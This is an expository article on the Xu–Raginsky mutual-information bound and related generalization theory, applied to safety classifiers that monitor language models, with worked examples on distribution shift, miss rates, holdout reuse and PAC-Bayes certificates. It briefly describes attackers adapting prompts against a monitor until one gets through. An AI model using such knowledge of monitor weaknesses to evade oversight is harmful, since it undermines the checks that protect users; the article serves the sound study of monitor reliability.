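# The Xu–Raginsky mutual-information bound and safety classifiers under shifted inputs

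## What is a safety classifier's measured error, and what can change after deployment?

The Xu–Raginsky bound is a theorem of statistical learning theory about overfitting, the tendency of a trained model to make fewer mistakes on the examples it learned from than on new ones. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, proved that the expected difference between the two error rates is small when the trained parameters carry little information about the training examples, relative to the number of examples. The theorem assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples.

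A safety classifier, or monitor, is a model that labels a prompt, a response or another model's activations as harmful or harmless. Developers train it on labelled examples, measure its error, and then place it between a language model and the public. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) lists ways in which the inputs can then drift from the calibration data: language changes, people mix languages, and attackers adapt to the filter. A classifier whose accuracy has fallen from 95% to 80% produces no error signal until somebody labels new traffic, which can take days or weeks in production.

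### One monitor, from prompt to verdict

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models (safety classifiers built from language models) with openly available weights. One version generates its verdict as text. Another, Stream Qwen3Guard, computes its verdict from the network's internal state, which makes it easier to analyze.

A prompt enters the network as a string of tokens (word fragments), followed by a special token that marks the end of the user's turn. The network turns each token into a vector and revises the vectors layer by layer. At the last layer, the vector for the closing token can contain information from the whole prompt. A small classification head multiplies this vector by a matrix of learned weights, normalizes the result, multiplies again, and converts the output into probabilities for three labels: safe, controversial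 and unsafe. To get a two-way label, the operator counts controversial prompts as harmful (strict mode) or harmless (loose mode).

The head's only input is a vector T, the monitor's internal representation of the prompt X. Other designs build T differently. *UniGuard* (2026) uses learned weights to pool the final-layer vectors of all the tokens into one, then feeds that to a linear classifier. Some monitors have no separate head, so T is whichever hidden layer an analyst chooses to study. In each design, the parameters W determine both how X becomes T and how T becomes a label.

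### Counting mistakes

Let Y be the correct label of prompt X under some written harm policy. The 0–1 loss is 1 when the monitor's label differs from Y and 0 when it matches, so the average 0–1 loss is the share of wrong labels. Training usually minimizes cross-entropy, a smoother substitute for the 0–1 loss, and developers count the wrong labels afterwards.

Write P for the distribution that supplies training and test examples (Xu and Raginsky call it μ) and Q for the distribution that the monitor meets in deployment. Both are distributions over pairs of a prompt and its correct label. The training sample S consists of n such pairs, which the theory takes to be independent draws from P. Three error rates follow:

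- Training error is the share of wrong labels on S itself.
- Held-out error is the share of wrong labels on a test set that training never touched.
- Deployment error is the expected share of wrong labels on inputs drawn from Q.

A classifier's measured error is either its training error or its held-out error, and anyone with the data can compute both. Estimating deployment error requires labelled examples from Q, which the developer seldom has. The generalization gap is the expected error on fresh data from P minus the error on the training data. If a monitor mislabels 2% of its training prompts and would mislabel 5% of fresh ones, the gap is three percentage points. The Xu–Raginsky bound limits the expected size of this gap and does not involve Q.

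*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes how Astroware AI, the company behind another open family of prompt classifiers, split a corpus of about 1.26 million records that it had generated from a written set of rules. It used 1,227,290 records for training, 21,710 for evaluation during development and 10,451 for the final test. Many harmful prompts in the corpus have a harmless twin on the same topic and in much the same words, and the corpus also includes translations of both. The company assigned each such group to a single split, because a classifier trained on one twin could pass a test on the other by recognizing the topic. The theory assumes that the n training records are independent draws, but they are not, because records in the same group are related.

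The miss rate is the share of harmful prompts that the monitor labels harmless, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless prompts that it labels harmful. Across seven public benchmarks, the smaller HaloGuard model had a miss rate of 9.5% and a false-alarm rate of 4.3%. Both rates were measured on held-out data, but the benchmarks are not samples from the company's own corpus, so the rates describe a distribution other than P. Miss rates vary widely between monitors. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, the best monitor, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen guard, missed about 16% of the unsafe content, and some larger models missed up to 75%.

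The overall error depends on how common harmful prompts are. If half of all prompts are harmful, HaloGuard's miss and false-alarm rates combine to an error of 6.9%. If one prompt in a hundred is harmful, they combine to about 4.4%, nearly all of it false alarms. In the second case, a monitor that let every prompt through would have an error of only 1%, despite a miss rate of 100%. A bound on 0–1 error therefore guarantees little about the miss rate when harmful prompts are rare. A useful guarantee about misses requires measuring and bounding the error on harmful prompts alone.

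### Two ways for the distribution to move

A distribution over labelled prompts specifies how often each prompt occurs and how likely each label is given the prompt. Either can change between P and Q.

*Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) defines covariate shift as a change in the mix of inputs while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then given cartoons of them. The correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat", although the training data contained no cartoons.

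After deployment, a monitor may receive prompts in a new language. About 27% of the training data for Qwen3Guard's generative version is Chinese and 22% is English, while all languages outside the thirteen most common together make up less than 6%. Suppose an operator opens the service in East Africa and half the prompts arrive in Swahili. A request for bomb-making instructions is as harmful in Swahili as in English, so the correct labels have not changed, but the monitor had few or no training examples in that language. In HaloGuard's preliminary tests, the miss rate was much higher for translated harmful prompts than for English ones. A new topic, such as a drug that came onto the market after training, has the same effect.

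Concept shift is a change in the probability of a label given the input. For a monitor, the usual cause is a change in the harm policy. *LPG* (2026) tested this by pairing unsafe samples with the rules that applied to them, then deleting only the rule each sample broke. The text stayed the same, but the correct label changed from unsafe to safe. Even DynaGuard-8B, a specialized guard model that was given the shortened list, changed its verdict on only 36% of the samples. A monitor that learned one policy in training and receives no rules at run time cannot switch its verdict in this way. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) creates the same situation with images, and OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the company's reasoning-based classifier when harms are evolving and the policy has to adapt quickly.

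Policies also differ between existing datasets. Switching Qwen3Guard's 4-billion-parameter text-generating model from strict to loose mode changes only how it treats controversial prompts. On the Aegis benchmark, the switch lowers the model's F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that are correct, from 90.8 to 76.3. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, it raises the score from 68.3 to 80.7. The two benchmarks contain different prompts, so this isn't purely concept shift, but the opposite changes in score are hard to explain unless the annotators drew the line between safe and harmful in different places. HaloGuard's developers manually reviewed their model's apparent mistakes and judged that 77% of the reviewed misses came from benchmark labels that their own rules would reverse, including the label for "Tell me a joke about men". That figure deserves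 some suspicion because the company was grading its own errors, but the example shows that a prompt's correct label depends on the policy.

Unlabelled prompts can show that half the traffic is now in Swahili, but not that the rules have changed (concept shift), since the prompts may look exactly as before. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest kind of shift for any learned model, because the change happens outside the learning procedure. The paper describes further learning, possibly from newly labelled examples, as the only way to deal with it.

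Real deployments often mix the two. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws safety rules from 17 regulatory sources in 13 jurisdictions. A monitor that moves from one jurisdiction to another may face a new language and new rules at the same time.

### Measuring difference and dependence

Four quantities from information theory and probability make "how far" and "how much" precise. Logarithms are natural, so information is measured in nats; one bit is 0.693 nats.

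Entropy measures uncertainty about a single variable. For a variable Y with outcome probabilities p(y), it is H(Y) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y). If harmful and harmless prompts are equally likely, the entropy of the label is 0.693 nats. If only one prompt in ten is harmful, the entropy falls to 0.325 nats, because guessing "harmless" is then right 90% of the time.

The KL divergence D(P‖Q) is the expected log-ratio of P to Q under P, or Σ P(x) ln[P(x)/Q(x)]. Suppose 90% of prompts are in English in training (P) but only 50% are in deployment (Q). If prompts are classed only as English or other, D(P‖Q) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.368 nats, while D(Q‖P) = 0.511 nats. If the training data were all English, D(P‖Q) would be 0.693 nats, but D(Q‖P) would be infinite because Q gives non-English prompts positive probability and P gives them zero.

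Total variation is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event. It lies between 0 and 1, even when a KL divergence is infinite. For the 90/10 and 50/50 shares, it is 0.4, the change in the share of English. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, which here is 0.43.

Mutual information measures how strongly two variables depend on each other. I(A;B) is the KL divergence from the joint distribution of A and B to the distribution they would have if they were independent with the same individual frequencies. If half of all prompts are harmful, and a monitor's flag matches the correct label four times in five for both harmful and harmless prompts, the mutual information between flag and label is 0.193 nats. It would be zero if the flag were a coin toss, and 0.693 if the flag were always right. It would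 also be 0.193 if the flag were wrong four times in five, because reversing the flag would then give the correct label four times in five.

With these definitions the two kinds of shift become two terms of one sum. Let G record whether a labelled prompt came from training or from deployment. Dong, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization*, write the total shift as

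I(X,Y;G) = I(X;G) + I(Y;G|X).

The covariate shift, I(X;G), is how much information the prompt alone provides about where it came from. The concept shift, I(Y;G|X), is how much more the label provides once the prompt is known. If training and deployment prompts are equally common in the pool and we consider only their language, the 90/10 and 50/50 shares give a covariate shift of about 0.10 nats. The concept shift is zero as long as the harm policy doesn't change.

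### Three pairs of variables

Several pairs of variables around a monitor have a mutual information, and the numbers are easy to confuse.

Training information, I(S;W), is the mutual information in the Xu–Raginsky bound. It measures how strongly the trained parameters W depend on the particular examples in the training sample S, where both vary across hypothetical repetitions with a new sample and a new training run. If training only used S to choose between two preset thresholds, W would have two possible values and I(S;W) could not exceed ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats, however many examples S held. Xu and Raginsky give the general version, a ceiling of ln k for k candidate models.

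Representation information, I(X;T), measures how much information about an input X is preserved in T, the monitor's internal representation that the head reads. Training is over, so W is fixed and the randomness is in which prompt arrives next. The quantity comes from work on the "information bottleneck", the idea that a good representation keeps what matters for the label and discards the rest. Hafez-Kolahi and Kasaei (2019), in *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning*, warn that for an ordinary deterministic network with continuous inputs, the true value of I(X;T) is infinite for almost any setting of the weights. This problem does not arise for prompts of limited length, because there are only finitely many of them.

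Input–monitor dependence, I(X′;W), is the mutual information between the deployment inputs X′ and the monitor's parameters W. It is zero when people write without regard to the monitor, because they would send the same prompts whatever its parameters. If an attacker instead submits draft after draft and keeps the one that gets through, the choice of X′ depends on W and the value is positive.

The training information I(S;W) measures how much the weights W depend on the training sample S, and I(X;T) measures how much information the representation T carries about a prompt X. Either can be low while the other is high. If the weights are random and untrained, I(S;W) is zero, yet T may preserve each prompt in full. A network can also memorize much of its training sample but pass only a single binary digit to its head, in which case I(X;T) is at most 0.693 nats while I(S;W) may be very large.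 Neither quantity shows whether someone outside is probing the monitor.

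## What does the Xu–Raginsky bound say, and why is it true?

Training is usually random, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random, so the same sample S can lead to different parameters W. Write L(w,P) for the expected share of wrong labels that a monitor with parameters w gives on fresh draws from P, and L(w,S) for its training error. The expected generalization gap is E[L(W,P) − L(W,S)], an average over the draw of S and the randomness of training. Theorem 1 of Xu and Raginsky limits its size:

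|E[L(W,P) − L(W,S)]| ≤ √(2σ² I(S;W) / n).

The number σ describes how widely the loss varies. A variable U is subgaussian with parameter σ if ln E[exp(λ(U − E[U]))] ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every real number λ. A normal variable with standard deviation σ satisfies this with equality, so the condition means tails no heavier than a normal variable's. The theorem requires that, for every possible w, the loss on a random example from P meets the condition with the same σ. Any loss confined to an interval of length c meets it with σ = c/2, whatever the distribution. For the 0–1 loss σ is therefore 1/2, and the bound becomes

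|E[L(W,P) − L(W,S)]| ≤ √(I(S;W) / (2n)).

The bound depends on the information per training example. If W is independent of S, the expected gap is zero. At 0.02 nats per example the bound is 10 percentage points, and at 2 nats it reaches 100 points and is vacuous. The theorem bounds the average gap over hypothetical repetitions, so the gap in a single training run can be larger. Xu and Raginsky have a separate high-probability version for single runs.

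### Lemma 1: how far dependence can move an average

The proof compares the real pair (S,W) with an imaginary pair in which S and W have the same individual distributions but are independent. It starts with a lemma about any two variables A and B. Let Ā and B̄ be independent copies of them. If f(Ā,B̄) is subgaussian with parameter σ, then

|E[f(A,B)] − E[f(Ā,B̄)]| ≤ √(2σ² I(A;B)).

The main tool is the Donsker–Varadhan formula. For any two distributions π and ρ, and any function F for which the right-hand side makes sense,

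D(π‖ρ) ≥ Eπ[F] − ln Eρ[exp F].

To see why, we multiply ρ by exp F and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one, which gives a new distribution τ. Writing out the logarithms gives D(π‖ρ) − D(π‖τ) = Eπ[F] − ln Eρ[exp F], and D(π‖τ) cannot be negative. Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, trace the formula to a 1975 paper by Donsker and Varadhan and possibly, under another name, to Gibbs in 1902.

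Now let π be the joint distribution of A and B, and let ρ be the distribution of the independent copies. By definition D(π‖ρ) is I(A;B). Write m for E[f(Ā,B̄)] and Δ for the difference E[f(A,B)] − m that the lemma is meant to bound. Choosing F = λ(f − m) gives

I(A;B) ≥ λΔ − ln E[exp(λ(f(Ā,B̄) − m))].

By the subgaussian condition, the logarithm is at most λ²σ²/2, so

I(A;B) ≥ λΔ − λ²σ²/2 for every λ.

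The right-hand side is a parabola in λ with maximum Δ²/(2σ²) at λ = Δ/σ². The inequality holds there too, so I(A;B) ≥ Δ²/(2σ²), which rearranges to the lemma. Since λ may be negative, the argument covers both signs of Δ.

The lemma's bound can be nearly exact. The flag from the previous section matches the label four times in five, and their mutual information is 0.193 nats. If f is 1 when flag and label match and 0 otherwise, its average is 0.8 for the real pair and 0.5 for independent copies, a difference of 0.30. The lemma's upper bound on this difference is √(0.193/2) ≈ 0.31.

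These steps do not use a training sample or the distribution P, so they hold for any two variables, even when the monitor's inputs shift.

### From the lemma to the theorem

Let g(s,w) = L(w,P) − L(w,s) be the gap for a particular sample s and set of parameters w. The theorem follows from the lemma with A = S, B = W and f = g. This step does need assumptions about the data, and each line is marked with the ones it uses.

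1. For every fixed w, E[g(S̄,w)] = 0. **(P alone.)** The training examples and the fresh examples come from the same distribution, so a monitor chosen without looking at the sample has the same expected error on both. If the fresh examples came from Q, this average would be L(w,Q) − L(w,P), which more training data would not shrink.
2. For every fixed w, g(S̄,w) is subgaussian with parameter σ/√n. **(P and independence of the examples.)** The logarithm in the subgaussian condition adds up over independent terms. Each of the n examples contributes at most (λ/n)²σ²/2, and the total is λ²σ²/(2n).
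3. The same holds when W̄ replaces the fixed w. **(Independence of S̄ and W̄, true by construction.)** The average of g is zero for every w, so averaging over w leaves the condition intact.
4. By Lemma 1, |E[g(S,W)]| ≤ √(2σ² I(S;W)/n). **(P alone.)** The left-hand side is the generalization gap only if "fresh data" means data from P.

The factor 1/√n comes entirely from the second line. If every record in S had an exact duplicate, S would contain only n/2 independent examples, and the bound would have to grow by a factor of √2. HaloGuard has a milder form of this problem because its harmful prompts are paired with harmless twins.

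Xu and Raginsky's proof has a small slip at this point. They apply the lemma to the training error L(w,S) instead of the gap, and state that L(W̄,S̄) is subgaussian with parameter σ/√n. This can be false, because monitors with different w can have different average errors. Suppose training ignores the data and produces a perfect monitor half the time and one that is always wrong the other half. Then L(W̄,S̄) is 0 or 1 with equal probability however large n is, and its parameter stays at 1/2. The theorem is still correct. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) avoids the problem by applying the Donsker–Varadhan formula to the gap, as above. *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* (Banerjee and Montúfar, 2021) derives the same bound from an exponential inequality due to Tong Zhang.

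### One threshold out of a thousand

Many monitors give each prompt a score, and the operator flags prompts that score above some threshold. Suppose the network is already trained, and a developer uses 10,000 new labelled prompts, drawn independently from P, to choose the best of 1,000 candidate thresholds. In the theorem, S is the set of 10,000 prompts and W is the chosen threshold. The error on these prompts is a training error because the developer used them to choose the threshold, even though the network wasn't trained on them.

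With 1,000 candidate thresholds, I(S;W) is at most ln 1000 ≈ 6.9 nats, so the expected gap is at most √(6.9/20,000) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points. If the chosen threshold mislabels 5% of the 10,000 prompts on average over repetitions, its expected error on fresh prompts from P is at most 6.9%.

The number of candidates has little effect on the bound. A million thresholds would raise it only to 2.6 points, while quadrupling the number of prompts would halve it. Unlike a bound that only counts the candidates, this one also falls if the choice is predictable, because I(S;W) cannot exceed the entropy of W. If the developer would choose the same threshold in 90% of repetitions, and each of the others equally often in the rest, the entropy is about 1.02 nats and the bound is 0.7 points.

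The 6.9 nats cover only the choice of threshold. If the developer had also trained the network on the same 10,000 prompts, the information in its weights about those prompts would count too. Xu and Raginsky show that when several procedures use the same data in turn, the final result contains at most as much information about the data as the sum of what each procedure adds, given the results of the earlier ones.

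The bound also does not tighten when the training error is low. For losses between 0 and 1, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues prove a version that does. It limits the expected error on fresh data to L + I/n + √(2LI/n), where L is the expected training error and I is I(S;W). In the threshold example with a training error of 2%, this limit is 2.6%, compared with 3.9% from Theorem 1. This version follows from a stronger result that, according to Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, Catoni published about a decade before Theorem 1. They say it attracted less attention, partly because he did not emphasize the role of mutual information.

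### What Russo and Zou had proved

The theorem builds directly on Russo and Zou's *Controlling Bias in Adaptive Data Analysis Using Information Theory* (2016), which bounded the bias that arises when an analyst looks at the data before deciding what to report. The extended version, *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015), gives the example of a scientist with data on 1,000 people who computes the correlation of each of 2,000 genes with weight change and reports the strongest. That correlation will probably be weaker in a new study, because luck helped make it the strongest.

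Suppose the analyst has m estimates φ₁ to φₘ with true values μ₁ to μₘ, each subgaussian with parameter σ, and reports number T. Russo and Zou proved that

|E[φ_T − μ_T]| ≤ σ√(2 I(T;φ)),

where φ stands for the whole list of estimates. To apply this to learning, let the estimates be the training errors of m candidate monitors and let T be the one that training selects. The bias is then the generalization gap. When each estimate is an average over n independent examples, σ shrinks to σ/√n and the formula has the same form as Theorem 1. Their proof treats each possible choice separately and measures each estimate from its own true value, so it avoids the slip described above.

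They also showed that the bound can be close to exact. If the estimates are independent normal variables with the same mean and the analyst reports the largest, the bias approaches σ√(2 ln m) as m grows. To compare this with the threshold example, suppose there are 1,000 monitors, each with a true error of 50%, whose mistakes are unrelated to one another. On 10,000 prompts, the lowest measured error will be about 1.6 percentage points too low on average, and the bound is 1.9. The bias should be smaller for real thresholds, because neighbouring thresholds disagree only on the few prompts that score between them. Trying 1,000 of them therefore gives far fewer than 1,000 separate chances of a low measured error by luck.

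At the other extreme, the bound can be far too high. Russo and Zou describe an analyst who uses the value of the first estimate only as a source of randomness for picking one of the others. If the estimates are independent, the information is ln(m − 1) but the bias is zero. So overfitting can occur when the information is high, but it doesn't have to.

Russo and Zou had assumed a finite list of candidates. Xu and Raginsky's Lemma 1 also works for infinitely many, including every setting of a network's continuous weights. They also replaced the information between W and the list of all candidates' training errors with I(S;W). This can make the bound larger but never smaller, because the training errors are computed from S. But I(S;W) is often much easier to work with, since it would be hopeless to list the training error of every possible network.

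The third addition concerns the expected absolute gap. A learning procedure whose gap is +10 points half the time and −10 points the other half has an expected gap of zero but an expected absolute gap of 10 points. Xu and Raginsky bounded the expected absolute gap by √(2σ²(I + ln 2)/n), where I may be either kind of information. The earlier bound was σ/√n + 36√(2σ²I/n). In the threshold example, the new bound is 1.9 points and the old one is 67.

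### One example at a time

I(S;W) can be very large, or infinite, when the gap is small. Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019), in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, dealt with some of these cases by measuring how much W depends on each training example separately. With Zᵢ for the i-th labelled example, their bound for the 0–1 loss is

|E[L(W,P) − L(W,S)]| ≤ (1/n) Σ √(I(W;Zᵢ)/2).

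The proof splits the gap into n parts, one for each example, and applies Theorem 1 to each part as if it were a sample of size one. When the examples are independent, the resulting bound is at least as tight as Theorem 1, because the terms I(W;Zᵢ) add up to at most I(S;W).

The single-example bound can be much tighter than Theorem 1. Suppose half of all prompts are harmful and W records only whether the number of harmful prompts in S is odd or even. W then holds 0.693 nats of information about S but none about any single prompt, because the other prompts are equally likely to make the total odd or even. Theorem 1 therefore allows a small expected gap, while the single-example bound shows that the expected gap is exactly zero.

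Bu and colleagues consider estimating the mean of a normal variable by averaging n observations, with squared error as the loss. The average is an exact function of continuous data, so I(S;W) is infinite and Theorem 1 is useless. But each observation has little influence on the average, so I(W;Zᵢ) is only ½ ln(n/(n − 1)), or about 0.00005 nats for n = 10,000. Their bound is therefore finite, but it is loose for large samples because it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, while the true gap is twice the variance divided by n. Theorem 1 also does not apply here because no single σ works for the squared error at every w. Bu and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring a tail condition only for the loss at a randomly drawn W̄.

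This version has another advantage for safety data, because its proof requires each example to come from P but doesn't require the examples to be independent of one another. It would therefore apply to a corpus of related prompts such as HaloGuard's, although it might no longer be tighter than the value computed from I(S;W). Both the training data and the fresh data must still come from P.

### Recognizing the training data instead of reconstructing it

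A continuous number can have infinitely many digits, so I(S;W) can be infinite when a model reveals even one training example exactly. Yet revealing one example in 10,000 hardly affects the generalization gap. Steinke and Zakynthinou instead use a measure that is always finite, based on how well someone who sees W could pick out the training examples from a list that also contains an equal number of unused ones.

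Draw n pairs of examples from P. For each pair, toss a fair coin to decide which example goes into S. The other is a "ghost", which exists only in the analysis and never enters training. Write Z̃ for the table of all 2n examples and U for the n coin tosses. The conditional mutual information I(W;U|Z̃) measures how much W reveals about the tosses to someone who already has the table. Each toss holds at most ln 2 nats, so the total can never exceed 0.693n. For any loss between 0 and 1, Steinke and Zakynthinou proved that

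|E[L(W,P) − L(W,S)]| ≤ √(2 I(W;U|Z̃) / n).

This result also follows from Lemma 1. The ghosts are fresh draws from P (this step uses only P), so the expected gap equals the average difference in loss between each ghost and its partner. If we keep the table fixed and replace U with new coin tosses independent of W, each difference lies between −1 and 1 and is equally likely to have either sign, so it has mean zero and is subgaussian with parameter 1. Because the tosses are independent, the average over n pairs is subgaussian with parameter 1/√n. Applying the lemma with this parameter gives the bound.

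For the same amount of information, this bound is twice the Xu–Raginsky bound for the 0–1 loss, because its parameter is 1 instead of 1/2. Banerjee and Montúfar give the exact relation between the two information terms: I(S;W) = I(W;Z̃) + I(W;U|Z̃). The conditional information is therefore never larger than I(S;W), but the new bound is tighter only if the conditional information is less than a quarter of I(S;W). The bound can also be finite but useless. When the conditional information is 0.5n nats, below its maximum of 0.693n, the bound already allows a gap of 100 points.

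If scores can take any real value and the developer may put the threshold anywhere, the limit of ln 1000 on I(S;W) no longer applies. *Towards a Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Generalization* (Haghifam, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2021) cites a theorem of Livni and Moran about thresholds on a scale of m possible values. By that theorem, for every learning rule there is a distribution on which either the error is large or I(S;W) grows with m. This holds even though thresholds are among the easiest classifiers to learn, with a VC dimension (the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way) of 1.

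Steinke and Zakynthinou prove that, for a family of VC dimension d, some rule for minimizing training error has a conditional information of at most d ln n + 2. With 10,000 prompts and a single threshold, this bound is 11.2 nats, which limits the gap to 4.7 points however finely the scores are measured. If the rule always achieves zero training error, a sharper formula that Haghifam and colleagues quote, I(W;U|Z̃)/(n ln 2), limits the expected error on fresh data from P to 0.16%.

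The conditional version does not work in every case. Haghifam and colleagues found families of classifiers for which the VC dimension does not limit the conditional information of any learner that must choose from the family. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues describe learning problems where most bounds of this type fail even though the gap is small. An older method proves that the gap is small by checking how much the loss changes when one training example is replaced.

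## What would the bound certify if deployment matched training?

Suppose the deployment distribution Q is identical to P. Prompts contain no new language, the harm policy stays the same, and live prompts are independent draws from the training distribution. Deployment error then equals expected error on fresh data, so Theorem 1 applies to it. But the theorem bounds only the gap between training and deployment error averaged over training samples and runs, while an operator has one monitor, trained on one sample in one run.

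In the threshold example, with 1,000 candidate thresholds and 10,000 prompts, the expected gap is at most 1.9 percentage points. This limits only the average over runs, so a single run can have a much larger gap. A procedure with a gap of 37 points in one run out of twenty, and no gap in the other nineteen, would satisfy the bound. An operator could not use the bound to determine whether their monitor came from the bad run.

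### From an average to a single run

Theorem 3 of Xu and Raginsky limits the probability of a large gap. Choose a tolerated gap α and a failure probability δ. If the sample has at least

n = (8σ²/α²) · (I(S;W)/δ + ln(2/δ))

examples, the gap exceeds α in at most a share δ of repetitions. For the 0–1 loss, the first factor is 2/α².

The proof for δ = 0.05 uses 20 independent repetitions, each with its own sample and monitor, and selects the one with the largest gap. Together, the 20 monitors carry at most 20·I(S;W) nats of information about the 20 samples, and selecting the worst one, along with the sign of its gap, adds at most ln 40. By Lemma 1, the expected largest gap is therefore at most √((20·I(S;W) + ln 40)/(2n)). If each repetition had more than a 5% chance of a gap above α, the chance that at least one of the 20 exceeded α would be more than 64%, so the expected largest gap would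 be more than α/2. This contradicts the limit when n is as large as the theorem requires.

Dividing by δ makes the bound much looser. In the threshold example, Theorem 3 allows a gap of 16.8 points at δ = 0.05. In *Learners that Use Little Information* (2017), Bassily, Moran and colleagues proved a similar theorem with better constants and showed that the division by δ is unavoidable if mutual information is all one knows about the training procedure.

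A made-up example shows why. Suppose there are 2n possible prompts, all equally likely, and training returns the same flawless monitor in all but one run in n. In the remaining run, it returns a monitor that has stored which prompts were in S and mislabels all the others. The stored list takes at most 2n bits, so I(S;W) is at most 2 bits on average. Yet the monitor from the bad run has zero training error and about 61% error on fresh prompts.

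When the list of candidates is finite, counting them works better. For one threshold fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a gap above α to 2exp(−2nα²). Summed over 1,000 thresholds, this limit is 5% at α = 2.3 points. So with 95% confidence, every threshold on the list has a gap of at most 2.3 points, including the one the developer picks. The same sum shows that gaps of 37 points would essentially never happen.

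A 95% guarantee still describes the procedure. It means that 95% of samples and runs end within the stated gap, but nobody knows whether the deployed monitor is among the other 5%. Every confidence interval has this limitation.

### An untouched test set

Everything so far concerns training error. A developer who has held back some labelled prompts can more simply use them to estimate the classifier's error. Let V be a test set of m independent draws from P that were not used in any part of training. The classifier is then independent of V, so an ordinary confidence interval for its error is valid (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*).

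The number of mistakes on V follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in m tosses of a biased coin. The 95% upper limit is the largest error rate at which the probability of seeing this many mistakes or fewer is still at least 5%. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) note in *Bound to Disagree* that no tighter limit is possible for a binomial count. A monitor that makes 50 mistakes on 1,000 test prompts has an upper limit of 6.3%.

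This calculation does not use I(S;W), so the limit would still be 6.3% even if the monitor had memorized its entire training sample, which would make Theorem 1 vacuous. The calculation does require the test prompts to be independent of the monitor and of one another. HaloGuard's final test records, like its training records, are related to one another, so an interval that treated them as independent would probably be too narrow.

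### What happens when developers reuse the test set

Mutual information matters again once someone uses V to make a choice. If a developer tests 100 monitors and ships the one with the lowest held-out error, W depends on V, and I(V;W) replaces I(S;W) in the bounds above. Dwork and colleagues observe that developers rarely use a holdout set only once. Developers use it to tune settings, select features and decide when to stop training.

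The number of test prompts needed depends on when the developer fixed the candidates. For T models fixed before anyone looks at V, *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) uses the same counting argument to give the required number as ln(2T/δ)/(2α²). Measuring one model to within 2 points at 95% confidence takes about 4,600 prompts, and measuring 100 takes about 10,400. But the formula fails if the developer designs the second model after seeing the first one's score, because the list of candidates then depends on V. A fresh test set for each of 100 rounds would avoid the problem, but would require about a million labelled prompts.

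Dwork and colleagues describe a less demanding solution, which is to count the bits of feedback the developer has received from V. If all the feedback fits in k bits, the developer can have arrived at no more than 2ᵏ different models, and the counting argument covers all of them. Suppose a team uses the same 10,000 test prompts for 20 rounds. If the team sees only "pass" or "fail" each time, its final model's held-out error is within 3.0 percentage points of the true error at 95% confidence. If it sees the exact number of mistakes each time, the margin grows to 9.7 points. If it used the prompts only once, the margin would be 1.4 points.

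These are worst-case figures, and the damage in practice has been smaller. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes new test sets that researchers built for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two heavily reused image benchmarks. Newer models that did better on the old set also did better on the new one, and there was little or no overfitting from reuse. Scores still generally fell, although the researchers had carefully followed the original procedure. Since reuse doesn't explain the fall, the most likely cause is a small difference between the old and new distributions.

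### Certificates from training data alone

Labels held out for a test set can't be used for training. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) avoids this by computing certificates from the training error. Its "judges" are guard models that label a prompt, a response or both as safe or unsafe.

A PAC-Bayes bound (PAC means "probably approximately correct") starts from a prior, a probability distribution over possible monitors fixed before seeing S. For a single trained monitor, the overfitting penalty K is the negative logarithm of its prior probability. Lamb and colleagues use a prior that favours monitors with short descriptions. A monitor whose description takes b bits has a prior probability of roughly 2⁻ᵇ or more, so K is at most about b ln 2 nats.

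The simplest version of the bound divides the failure probability δ among all possible monitors in proportion to their prior probability, then applies Hoeffding's inequality to each. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of S, every monitor w satisfies

L(w,P) ≤ L(w,S) + √((K + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

This holds for all monitors at once, so it holds for whichever one training produces, without averaging over training runs. The published certificates use a formula that is about 1.5 points tighter on average.

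Lamb and colleagues keep descriptions short by freezing an existing guard model and training only an adaptor, a small set of adjustments to its weights. The standard type, LoRA, adds a pair of narrow trainable matrices to each weight matrix it adjusts. On the largest dataset, LoRA adaptors took between 0.8 and 28 million bits to describe. The paper's variant, LoRA-GT, trains as few as one number per layer and rounds each to 2 bits. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, which has 32 layers, these numbers take 64 bits. One 16-bit scaling factor for the whole network brings the total to 80 bits, while a separate factor for each layer would bring it to 576.

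The experiments covered two sizes of Llama Guard 3 and three of Qwen3Guard, on four datasets. The ranges below are for the LoRA-GT versions of these five models, with δ = 0.05.

| Dataset | Training examples | Held-out test error | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% |
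| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

On BeaverTails, the certificates of 16.9% to 22.6% are within two points of the measured test errors. Standard LoRA's certificate was a vacuous 100% in every case. Even its shortest description on BeaverTails allows a gap of about 96 points by the formula above.

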